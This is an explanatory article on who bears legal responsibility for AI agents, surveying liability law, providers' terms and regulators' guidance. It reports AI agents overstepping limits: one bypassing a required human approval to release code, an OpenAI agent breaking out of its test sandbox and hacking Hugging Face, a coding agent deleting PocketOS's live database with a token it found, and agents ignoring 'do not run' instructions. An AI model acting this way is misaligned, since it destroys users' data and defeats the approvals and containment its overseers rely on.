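# Who is responsible for the safe use of AI agents, and what norms should govern their supervision

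## AI agents, the people around them and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is software built on an AI model. It plans and takes a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal someone has set. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and manage calendars, and individuals use them as personal assistants. When an agent causes harm, several parties have usually contributed. They include the company that trained the model, the company that turned it into a product, sometimes an organisation that deployed it, and the person who gave it the task. Lawyers, regulators and companies disagree about which of them should have prevented the harm and which should pay for it.

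### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent takes actions itself. For example, a receptionist at a dental practice may need to move Thursday's patients to the following week because the only dentist, Dr Lee, is ill. A chatbot could draft a message for her, but she would still look up the numbers, find the free slots, send the messages and change the calendar herself. While doing this, she would probably notice that one patient had a swollen jaw and should not wait.

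With an agent, she types a single instruction to move Thursday's patients to next week. The agent's language model breaks that goal into smaller tasks. For the first task, it picks a tool, a piece of ordinary code that reads the practice's calendar. The tool returns eleven names. The model calls the calendar again to find free slots and uses a messaging tool to text each patient. When one replies that they can't come on Tuesday, the model offers Wednesday. Then it writes the new times into the calendar and reports that it has finished.

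*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community, identifies autonomy, planning and the power to act through tools as the features that matter for liability. Autonomy comes in degrees. For example, a medical practice could require its receptionist to approve every message an agent sends, or it could show her only the final report. The tools largely determine how much damage is possible. An agent that can only read the calendar cannot cancel an appointment, while one with access to billing could charge the wrong patient.

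The receptionist chose the goal and left the agent to decide how to reach it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call these two kinds of choice "goal autonomy" and "solution autonomy". They see the regulatory problem in the second, because the agent's method can surprise everyone. IMDA's working group heard of a real case in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. Agents can also recruit other agents as helpers, some of them untrustworthy, and an agent's later explanation is not a reliable record of why it acted, as Reed and colleagues point out.

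### The chain from developer to third party

Several companies stand between the receptionist and the model. IMDA's working group drew up a list of what each party controls, and a shortened version, for the dental practice, looks like this:

| Role | In the example | What it can change | What is usually out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the AI model | Training data, safety tests, built-in limits on the model's output | How others adapt the model and what users ask of it |
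| Tool maker | The supplier of the calendar and messaging connections | How the tool works, who may call it and how often | When an agent will call the tool, and why |
| Agent provider | The software company that sells the scheduling agent | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval steps | How the practice uses the agent; the quality of the practice's data |
| Deployer | The dental practice | Which jobs the agent gets; what it may read, write or delete; house rules for staff | Design flaws in the agent, failures of outside tools |
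| End user | The receptionist | The instruction, any limits she adds, her approvals | Faults in the model or product that nobody has told her about |
| Third party | The patient | Almost nothing beforehand; he can complain or claim afterwards | The agent's design, limits and instructions |

One company can hold several roles. A model developer that sells its own assistant to the public is also the agent provider, and a practice that wrote its own scheduling agent would be both agent provider and deployer. (Model developers and agent providers together are the agent's builders.) Control also depends on how a product reaches its customers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but it can't do so once the customer has downloaded a copy.

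No one in the chain from developer to user knows all of an AI agent's risks. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use them, while users know the use but may never hear of the weaknesses. Commercial secrecy explains part of this gap. Other risks are unknown to everyone because they appear only when the model, the tools and the customer's data are combined. Suppose a developer knows that its model sometimes overlooks free-text notes, and a receptionist at a medical practice knows that staff write "urgent" in those notes. Someone would need to know both facts to foresee that the agent could miss an urgent case.

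The end user is whoever gives the agent its task, at work or in private life. Supervising an agent means setting its task and limits, watching its work, stepping in when needed and checking the result. A receptionist who uses an agent at work shares this supervision with her employer, the deployer, which chose the agent, set its permissions and can train her. When she uses an agent at home to plan a holiday, she has no organisation above her and does nearly all the supervision herself, with whatever controls the agent provider has given her.

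### One word, several deployers

"Deployer" ordinarily means an organisation that uses an agent in its own business or offers it to its customers, but legislators have given the word other meanings.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes professional from personal use. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the activity is personal and non-professional. Professional users therefore count as deployers even when they work alone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give freelancers, journalists and doctors as examples, and contrast them with a private person who runs facial recognition at the entrance to their home.

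Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers. The company is the deployer, even without technical control of the software, as long as it decides how and for what purposes to use it. This settles the receptionist's case, but the law firm Freshfields finds it unclear whether an employer becomes a deployer if it merely tolerates staff using a free AI tool in a browser.

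Colorado defines "deployer" much more narrowly. The state replaced its earlier AI law in May 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The duties in the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), are due to begin on 1 January 2027. It defines a deployer as a business that uses automated technology to materially influence "consequential decisions" about people, in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Routine scheduling is excluded unless it materially influences access to such services. The dental practice would therefore probably not be a deployer in Colorado unless its agent began to affect who gets treatment.

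In South Korea, the label applies to a different company. The law firm Shin & Kim translates one category in the country's AI Basic Act as "AI deployer". ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes that category as including businesses that build a developer's AI into systems they sell to users. That would include the software company that sold the practice its agent. Reed and colleagues likewise reserve "deployer" for the firms between developer and user, and call the EU's deployer a "user". Saying that "the deployer is responsible" is therefore unclear without specifying whose definition is being used.

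### Four things "responsible" can mean

Calling a person responsible for harm can mean that they had the task of preventing it, that they deserve blame for it, that they must answer for it to an employer or a profession, or that they owe compensation. People confuse these four meanings because all of them often apply to the same person.

They need not. Suppose the scheduling agent draws up the new timetable and asks the receptionist to approve it. She is busy and approves it without reading it. The patient with the swollen jaw waits six days, the infection spreads, and he spends a week in hospital without pay.

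It was the practice manager's job to prevent this. He set the agent's permissions, insisted on the approval step and taught the staff to look for urgent cases, and since he did all that properly, it would be odd to blame him. The receptionist is to blame, at least on these facts. Dr Lee, who was in bed with flu, may have to explain to her professional regulator what cover she had arranged for urgent patients. The practice or its insurer will most likely compensate the patient for lost wages, because employers generally pay for their employees' carelessness at work.

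If the agent provider had learned in testing that its product hid urgent notes from the person approving the timetable, and had kept quiet about it, most people would shift the blame to the provider. The manager would still have had the task, and Dr Lee would still have to answer to her regulator.

The agent itself carries none of these responsibilities. IMDA's working group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons and that nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable. The group also listed several aims to consider when deciding which human or company should be liable, including holding wrongdoers to account, compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct and leaving room for innovation. These aims can conflict. For example, making the wrongdoer liable may leave the victim uncompensated if the wrongdoer has no money.

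### How private law moves a loss

Private law, which governs claims between people and companies, deals mainly with the last of those four senses, who owes compensation. The person who suffers a loss bears it unless a legal rule requires someone else to compensate them.

**Negligence** is liability for harm that a person causes by falling below the standard of care, which is how careful the law expects someone in that role to be. The claimant must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his loss, and that the loss was of a foreseeable kind. The patient could probably show all of this against the receptionist. A dental practice and its staff clearly owe their patients a duty of care, approving a list without reading it is careless, reading it would have revealed the urgent case, and a worse infection is a foreseeable result of delay.

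Other claims involving agents are harder. What an agent does depends on the model's training, the provider's design and the user's instruction, and a claimant may not have access to the code or records needed to separate their effects. Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because courts generally ask about the type of harm, not exactly how it happened. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial loss, even if it never imagined theft.

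**Strict liability** is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. In the English case of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The case established that a landowner who brings something dangerous onto their land must pay for the damage if it escapes, however careful they were. Product liability works similarly for defective goods, although the claimant must still prove the defect. Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses from AI, according to IMDA, but the EU's revised directive applies to defects in AI systems that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

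**Vicarious liability** is liability for what someone else does on one's behalf. It is the reason the practice pays for the receptionist's mistake even if it trained her well. One might want to treat the agent as another member of staff and the practice as its employer, but vicarious liability ordinarily starts from a wrong that a person committed, and software is not a person in law. Reed and colleagues see practical limits to the comparison as well: an agent that an outside company developed may tolerate very different risks from the firm that uses it, and the firm cannot easily detect or correct the difference. IMDA's working group briefly considered the law of agency, under which one legal person acts for another, and then chose to concentrate on contract and tort. (Tort is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and it includes negligence and some forms of strict liability.)

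**Contract** lets parties divide the risk in advance. The practice and the software company can agree who pays if the agent fails. A company whose agent buys supplies, and whose staff check the purchases once a week, can negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within the week. But a contract usually binds only those who made it, so the patient cannot enforce a promise that the software company made to the practice. Terms also tend to favour the party with more bargaining power, and a large provider may state that agents sometimes act unexpectedly and that the customer accepts the consequences. Some countries, including Singapore, limit such disclaimers.

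### Four views of who should answer

Some people think whoever directs an agent should be responsible for what it does, because that person chose the task. Others assign responsibility to the organisation that deploys the agent, since it decides where the agent works and under what limits. A third group would place the main responsibility on the builders, who shape how the agent behaves before any customer uses it. Still others would entrust supervision to trained professionals, who follow their profession's rules and can lose their standing if they break them.

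## The view that the person who directs an agent answers for it

Suppose a freelance web designer tells an AI agent to clear unused images out of a client's online shop, and the agent deletes the product photos as well. On this view, she answers for the loss. She chose the job, gave the agent the shop's password, and collects the fee. She also knew, or could have asked, whether the client kept copies of the photos, while the company that trained the model didn't know the shop existed.

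People readily accept this with simpler tools. If she had deleted the photos with a free script from the internet, she could hardly tell her client to seek compensation from the script's author. People who hold this view see no reason why she should be less responsible when the software can plan.

They also worry that shifting the cost to someone else would make users careless. Suppose the designer needs half an hour, worth $40, to copy the photos and restrict the agent to one folder. If that cuts the chance of a $10,000 loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it saves $90 on average, so she ought to do it. But if the agent provider pays for every loss, she gives up $40 of her time and gains nothing. Economists call this moral hazard. The provider would probably raise its prices to cover the extra claims, so careful customers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

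This is a good argument for making users bear some of the losses they could have prevented, but it doesn't show that they should bear all of them, because the same reasoning applies to the provider. A provider that pays nothing when its agent deletes the wrong files has less reason to build a confirmation step. Even with compensation, the designer would still have a reason to be careful, because she could lose the client.

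### Supervising agents as we supervise people

It would be unfair to hold users responsible for agents they had no practical way to control. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, argues that control is feasible because people have long delegated work to others who might make mistakes or pursue their own ends. Lee is writing about whether humans will lose control of AI and says little about legal liability, but his argument is relevant to whether users can fairly be held responsible.

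Lee's own first attempt to supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went badly. Lee had to approve each potentially harmful command while testing it, often without understanding what the command was for. The requests became annoying, and Lee started giving blanket permission for common ones. Limiting the agent's access worked better. Claude Code could reach only the files in its working folder, so a mistake could not spread to Lee's emails or system files. Some other coding agents run in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards.

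Security specialists call this the principle of least privilege, and employers already apply it to people. A new employee gets a key to her own office and not to everyone else's. Lee thinks the principle is easier to apply to agents, because a company can start a fresh copy for each task and give it only what that task needs. The company can then review the result as it would a person's work before anyone uses it. Software teams already run automatic tests, ask an experienced developer to read the code, release it to a small share of users first, and keep a record of every change so that they can reverse it.

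These methods suit a software company better than they suit the freelance designer, who has no colleague to read the agent's work. Anthropic had built even the folder limit that reassured Lee. A limit on access also fails if the agent can get around it. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, recounts how an OpenAI agent under test in the summer of 2026 exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked the AI repository Hugging Face. An agent tidying up a shop's images is a much milder case, and least privilege would still prevent many ordinary accidents. But Lee's claim that the familiar techniques "should work just fine" now looks too confident.

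### What coding-tool providers put in their terms

Software developers already work under contracts that reflect this view. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently, coded the clauses on ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and automated or delegated use, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

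The nine providers give users rights in what their tools produce and make users responsible for it. OpenAI, for example, transfers whatever rights it has in the output to users, but requires them to check that the output is accurate and suits their purpose. Anthropic also transfers its rights, and warns that use is "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". The warning covers "actions", which Anthropic defines to include manipulating software and interacting with other systems, so it applies to what an agent does as well as what it writes. GitHub requires users of its Copilot assistant to ensure that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's intellectual property or privacy.

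The providers differ more over money. Several require an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses:

- Replit's users must cover any loss that Replit suffers as a result of their use of the platform.
- Cursor's users must cover claims that arise from unauthorised use, from breaches of the law or of other people's rights, or from content they submit.
- JetBrains's users must cover claims about their inputs and outputs.
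- OpenAI offers an indemnity in the other direction to business customers, for some claims about output. A customer loses that protection by disabling or ignoring the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, and test versions of products carry no protection at all.

Anthropic's consumer terms also cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. If the web designer had paid $60 and lost $10,000, she could recover at most $100 under that clause, and only if she had a valid claim.

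Nine providers is a small sample, and some of the differences may arise because Treude compared one company's consumer terms with another's business terms. The comparison covers only the written terms, some of which courts may refuse to enforce. The designer's client never agreed to any of these terms, so they would not stop him from suing the provider.

Treude mainly criticizes the terms for treating everything an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did on its own. That made sense when the tool suggested a line of code and a programmer accepted or rejected it, but it makes less sense when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes. Treude suggests recording responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, making the change and releasing it. Tools would need to log the instructions, the agent's actions and the model version,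 so that a user who has promised to check the work has a way to do so.

### No blaming the machine

California has turned one part of this view into law. Assembly Bill 316 added a section to the state's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

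All other defences remain, and the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* specifically preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the client sued the web designer in California, the designer could argue that the photos were gone before the agent started, that no careful person would have expected it to touch them, or that the agent provider knew about the fault and kept quiet. She could not defend herself just by saying that the agent deleted the photos by itself.

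AB 316 doesn't make her liable, either. Under existing law, as the California Legislature (2025) summarised it in its analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness contributed. The client would still have to prove his case against the designer. If she sued the agent provider for negligence instead, her own carelessness could reduce her damages, which partly answers the worry about moral hazard.

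The bill therefore supports the idea that no one should escape responsibility by blaming a machine, but it doesn't place that responsibility on the user rather than the builder. Its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, seems to have been thinking mostly about builders. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from her office, gives examples of AI coaxing children into self-harm or suicide. It would be odd to hold the child responsible in those cases for having directed the software.

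Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took up the same theme at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" (quoted by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes from this that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and with what permissions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson also objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson added that audit trails had undercut AI companies' claims to have lost control of a system, because the trails showed the system following its instructions.

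It is less clear whom Ferguson meant by "someone". According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents, though Hennis thinks the same logic applies to any company whose staff instruct an agent. The timing favours Reuters's reading, because AI companies' own agents had recently broken out of tests, and within days of the speech there were reports that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When OpenAI tests its own agent, the same company builds and directs it. Ferguson's remarks don't settle what should happen when a customer gives a sensible instruction and the agent does something else.

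Ferguson had earlier taken a position more favourable to builders. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa explains, he held that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it. That would leave responsibility for most deliberate misuse with the user. Neither the dissent nor the conference remarks are binding law.

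Hacking law shows how hard it can be to identify the responsible person. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled in the summer of 2026 that an AI agent does not itself "access" a computer under the federal hacking statute. A person does, and Masnick considers working out which person the challenging part. The statute also requires intent. If a user asks an agent for a tidy website and the agent breaks into a computer, the user did not intend the break-in, and perhaps nobody else did either. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

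### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. In an unrelated file, it found an access token, which works like a password for software. It used the token to tell Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the backups seemed to disappear with it.

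PocketOS had supplied the access without realising how much it was granting. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could also delete data. He complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, and that this one covered the whole account. But he conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

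The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Cursor advertised guardrails against damage to live systems, according to Crane, and recommended human approval for sensitive operations. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its dashboard. But the agent used an older route into Railway's system, where deletion was immediate and Railway offered no undo. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

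Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers, but put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. He emphasized the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken, although such explanations are unreliable. Mason Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed any action. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes none from either.

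Railway was able to restore the database from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane. It also added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. Before the data was restored, PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday morning with no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

PocketOS directed the agent, and it could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token out of the agent's reach, or limited the damage by keeping a recent backup with another company. A business that holds other companies' records should probably do both, whether or not it uses AI. But Crane says he didn't know what the token could do, and Railway was in a much better position to know. Railway could also protect all its customers with a single change, which it made within days. If a rental business sued PocketOS in California, AB 316 would stop PocketOS from blaming the agent's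 autonomy, but PocketOS could still argue that Railway and Cursor shared the fault. That seems fairer than holding PocketOS responsible for everything because it gave the agent its task.

### Terms that users cannot negotiate

The main objection to this view is that users cannot negotiate the terms they accept or see the risks they take on. Treude found that the obligations in coding tools' terms rarely appear in the product itself, so a developer may encounter them only when opening an account. Even a developer who had read them would find some hard to meet. GitHub's users must make sure that a suggestion does not infringe anyone's intellectual property, but a programmer cannot compare each suggestion with all existing code.

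Careful instructions don't always help, either. Crane describes an earlier incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a "critical bug" in the feature meant to enforce such limits. The user had directed the agent correctly, and it is hard to see what else they should have done.

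Defenders of the view can reply that negligence law requires only reasonable care, and that a court can expect less of a lay user than of a software engineer. A person who gave a clear instruction and could not have known about the bug would not have been careless, and so would not be liable in negligence.

This is a reasonable answer to claims by third parties, but it doesn't address the providers' contracts. Replit's indemnity, as Treude quotes it, covers any loss from a customer's use of the platform, with no mention of whether the customer was careless. A lower standard of care would not help a customer who had promised to pay regardless. Courts or legislators would also have to limit the contract terms to protect such users. This view also leaves open who else must bear the loss when a user is not liable because she took reasonable care.

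### Private users

A person using an agent at home can reasonably be expected to decide which accounts to connect, set a spending limit, read a booking before confirming it and stop the agent when it is obviously doing something wrong. Expecting her to check the permissions of an access token would be unreasonable. Even Lee, who writes about technology for a living, often couldn't tell what Claude Code was asking permission to do.

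In another of Crane's examples, a user asked Cursor to find duplicate articles, and it deleted their dissertation, applications and personal data. No ordinary person would expect a search for duplicates to erase a computer, though one could say that everyone should keep a copy of their dissertation. The user also made no profit that could cover the loss.

The moral hazard argument is also weaker here. Much of what can go wrong at home, such as lost photos or a wrong booking, hurts the user herself. Money would not fully make up for some of it, so she has a reason to be careful even if the provider compensates her. The argument is stronger when her agent might harm other people, for instance by sending a friend's medical details to the wrong address.

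European law already treats private losses differently from professional ones. Hennis explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers lost data only if the person who lost it doesn't use it for work. The directive could therefore cover family photos that a defective agent deleted, but it would not cover PocketOS's booking records.

### Professional users

The view is more convincing for people who use agents to earn money. They know their trade and choose which jobs to give an agent. They can include the cost of precautions, and sometimes of insurance, in their prices. A court could compare their conduct with that of others in the same line of work. For a freelance developer, reasonable care might mean keeping test systems separate from live ones, giving the agent only the access it needs, and storing a backup where the agent cannot reach it.

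But being a professional does not give someone bargaining power. A large company may negotiate with a provider or qualify for OpenAI's indemnity, while a freelancer usually has to accept the standard terms. It is fair to hold the designer responsible to her client for failing to copy the photos, but harder to justify making her cover the provider's losses from a fault that only the provider could have found.

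If she worked for a web design firm, she might type the same instruction, but her employer would usually have chosen the agent, accepted the provider's terms and set the permissions.

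## The view that the organisation deploying an agent is responsible

A web design firm can protect a client's photos from an agent better than any one of its designers can. The firm decides whether the agent works on the client's live shop or on a copy. It can also restrict the agent to one folder, teach staff what to check and keep a log of every change. On this view, the firm answers to the client for that reason, regardless of which designer typed the instruction or which company trained the model.

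Precautions are also cheaper for a firm. If its 20 designers each do 50 such jobs a year and spend half an hour, worth $40, copying files before each one, the firm pays $40,000 a year in staff time. An automatic nightly backup would probably cost much less, and nobody could forget to make it. The firm also learns faster from accidents. If 1 job in 100 goes wrong, a freelancer who does 50 jobs a year sees about one accident every two years, while the firm sees about ten a year, which is enough to notice a pattern.

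The firm also keeps the profit from the agent's work and, unlike a salaried designer, can buy insurance or raise its prices slightly to cover losses. The client knows which firm he hired, but he may not know which model it used or which of several companies supplied the faulty part.

### The employer analogy

Employers already pay for their employees' mistakes for much the same reasons. English courts hold one party vicariously liable for another's wrong only if their relationship was employment or something close to it, and the wrongful act was closely connected with the work. A van driver who carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery round meets both tests. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court found that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor's leak of staff payroll data, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company and not doing his job.

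Vicarious liability doesn't cover an agent's mistakes, because software is not a legal person. Suppose the design firm's agent publishes the home addresses of a shop's customers, though nobody at the firm was careless. The firm would be liable if a careless designer had published them, but here there is no negligence for it to answer for. The customers would need another basis for their claim, such as data protection law. It seems perverse that a firm could reduce what it owes by replacing a careful employee with an agent.

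Legislators or courts could close this gap by extending the rule. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed something like this in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), suggesting that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company controls it and seeks to benefit from it. Courts would still need a way to decide when an agent had done something wrong. They know roughly what to expect of a careful van driver but have no comparable standard for a scheduling agent.

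### What agency law offers

Under the law of agency, a company whose purchasing manager orders 50 chairs must pay for them, because it gave her authority to buy. It may have to pay even if it had privately told her to stop buying furniture, as long as it had led the seller to believe she still had authority. Her duties to the company include loyalty and staying within her instructions.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses this body of law, together with economists' work on delegation, to analyse AI agents. One example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The user hasn't said which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt groups such difficulties under the headings that lawyers and economists use for human agents: the agent knows things the principal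 doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. (The principal is the person for whom an agent acts.)

This is a useful list of what a deployer should settle before switching an agent on. Agency law helps less with making the agent comply. Principals usually rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt argues that all of these may fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. For example, a sales bonus doesn't motivate software, and a person who can review ten orders a day can't keep up with an agent that places ten thousand. Kolt concludes that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

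AI agents may also not fit the legal definition of agency. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law that Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Its commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In the UK, *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, treats it as an open question whether AI agents are "agents" in the legal sense.

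The instrument theory arguably supports deployer responsibility better than the employer analogy does. If an agent is only a tool, a company that uses one to order chairs has ordered the chairs itself, and cannot easily argue that the tool exceeded its authority.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot's answer to a customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia that lawyers now cite around the world. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers while booking flights to Toronto. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not give these refunds after travel, according to a page of its website that the chatbot's answer linked to.

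The province's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. A California statute, AB 316, now excludes a similar defence.

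The tribunal found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, so it didn't need the employer analogy. Because the decision rests on that failure, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked, the tribunal did not decide what a deployer owes when thoroughly tested software still gets something wrong. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent might have issued the refund. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

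Later rulings have taken a similar approach. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled against a business information service whose software had wrongly published that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The service argued that no human had been involved. The court held the service responsible because it had chosen to use the software.

A US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, extends responsibility in the other direction, from deployers to their supplier. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at many different companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. This theory avoids the problem of definition, because the legal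 agent is the software company, not the software. The judge decided only that Mobley could pursue the claim, not whether anyone had discriminated.

### The UK regulators' position

British regulators have stated the case for deployer responsibility most directly. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. It tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's conduct just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

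The CMA also says that a business whose agent handles refunds should set it up to respect customers' statutory rights and any more generous terms in the business's own contracts, and should test it before use. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent keeps failing to apply an extended returns period, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflow. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might also have to compensate customers.

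The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is. The employer analogy works better here than in negligence because consumer law places the duty to treat customers fairly directly on the business. If its agent tells a customer that she cannot return a faulty kettle, the business has misled her, whether or not software can itself commit a wrong.

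The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise holds that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. It is a foresight paper, dated 31 March, and is explicitly not a statement of policy.

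The paper imagines a large retailer whose agent recommends products, books deliveries and issues refunds within set spending limits. All four regulators might take an interest in it:

- The ICO might ask whether a person is meaningfully involved when the agent decides to offer a customer credit.
- The FCA's rules could apply if the agent recommends store credit or insurance.
- Ofcom might regulate the agent as a search service if it searches several websites.
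- The CMA might object to unfair refusals of refunds, or to the agent's pricing tools colluding with a competitor's.

Most of these duties would fall on the retailer. But the DRCF also discusses the "many hands problem", in which responsibility is split among so many companies that it is hard to hold any of them to account. It describes how each can reduce risk: model providers can build controls for monitoring an agent and shutting it down, companies that turn models into products can adapt those controls to particular uses, and deployers can oversee the agent in operation. This is closer to shared responsibility than the CMA's employee analogy is.

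The FCA set out its own expectations on 24 November 2026. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI system or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would contain those risks, including under stress. (The rules that hold senior managers personally to account resemble those of a profession.)

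Banks must also prepare for agents they did not deploy. If a customer's own agent orders a payment, the bank needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Albu reports that the FCA asks firms to consider whether they should accept such payments at all, and what liabilities they would take on by accepting them.

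### When the deployer is also the builder

The regulators' most recent statements are mainly about personal agents, which consumers use to shop, switch energy suppliers or manage their money. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers about their work on personal agents and what they expect of the firms launching them. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open".

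Loosemore's example of a personal agent is Meta's Muse, for which Meta is the model developer, agent provider and deployer. This overlap is common. Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have all put their own agents into browsers and apps since early 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*. When a regulator says that the firm deploying a personal agent is responsible, that firm is often also the one that built it.

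The CMA has gone furthest on this point. In a policy paper summarised by the law firm Ashurst, it considers an agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and buys things for a consumer. The safeguards it lists include making the business accept liability for what the agent does and requiring the agent to get the user's confirmation. It is less clear whether UK law already requires businesses to accept this liability. The law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the application of consumer law to such agents "uncertain and untested".

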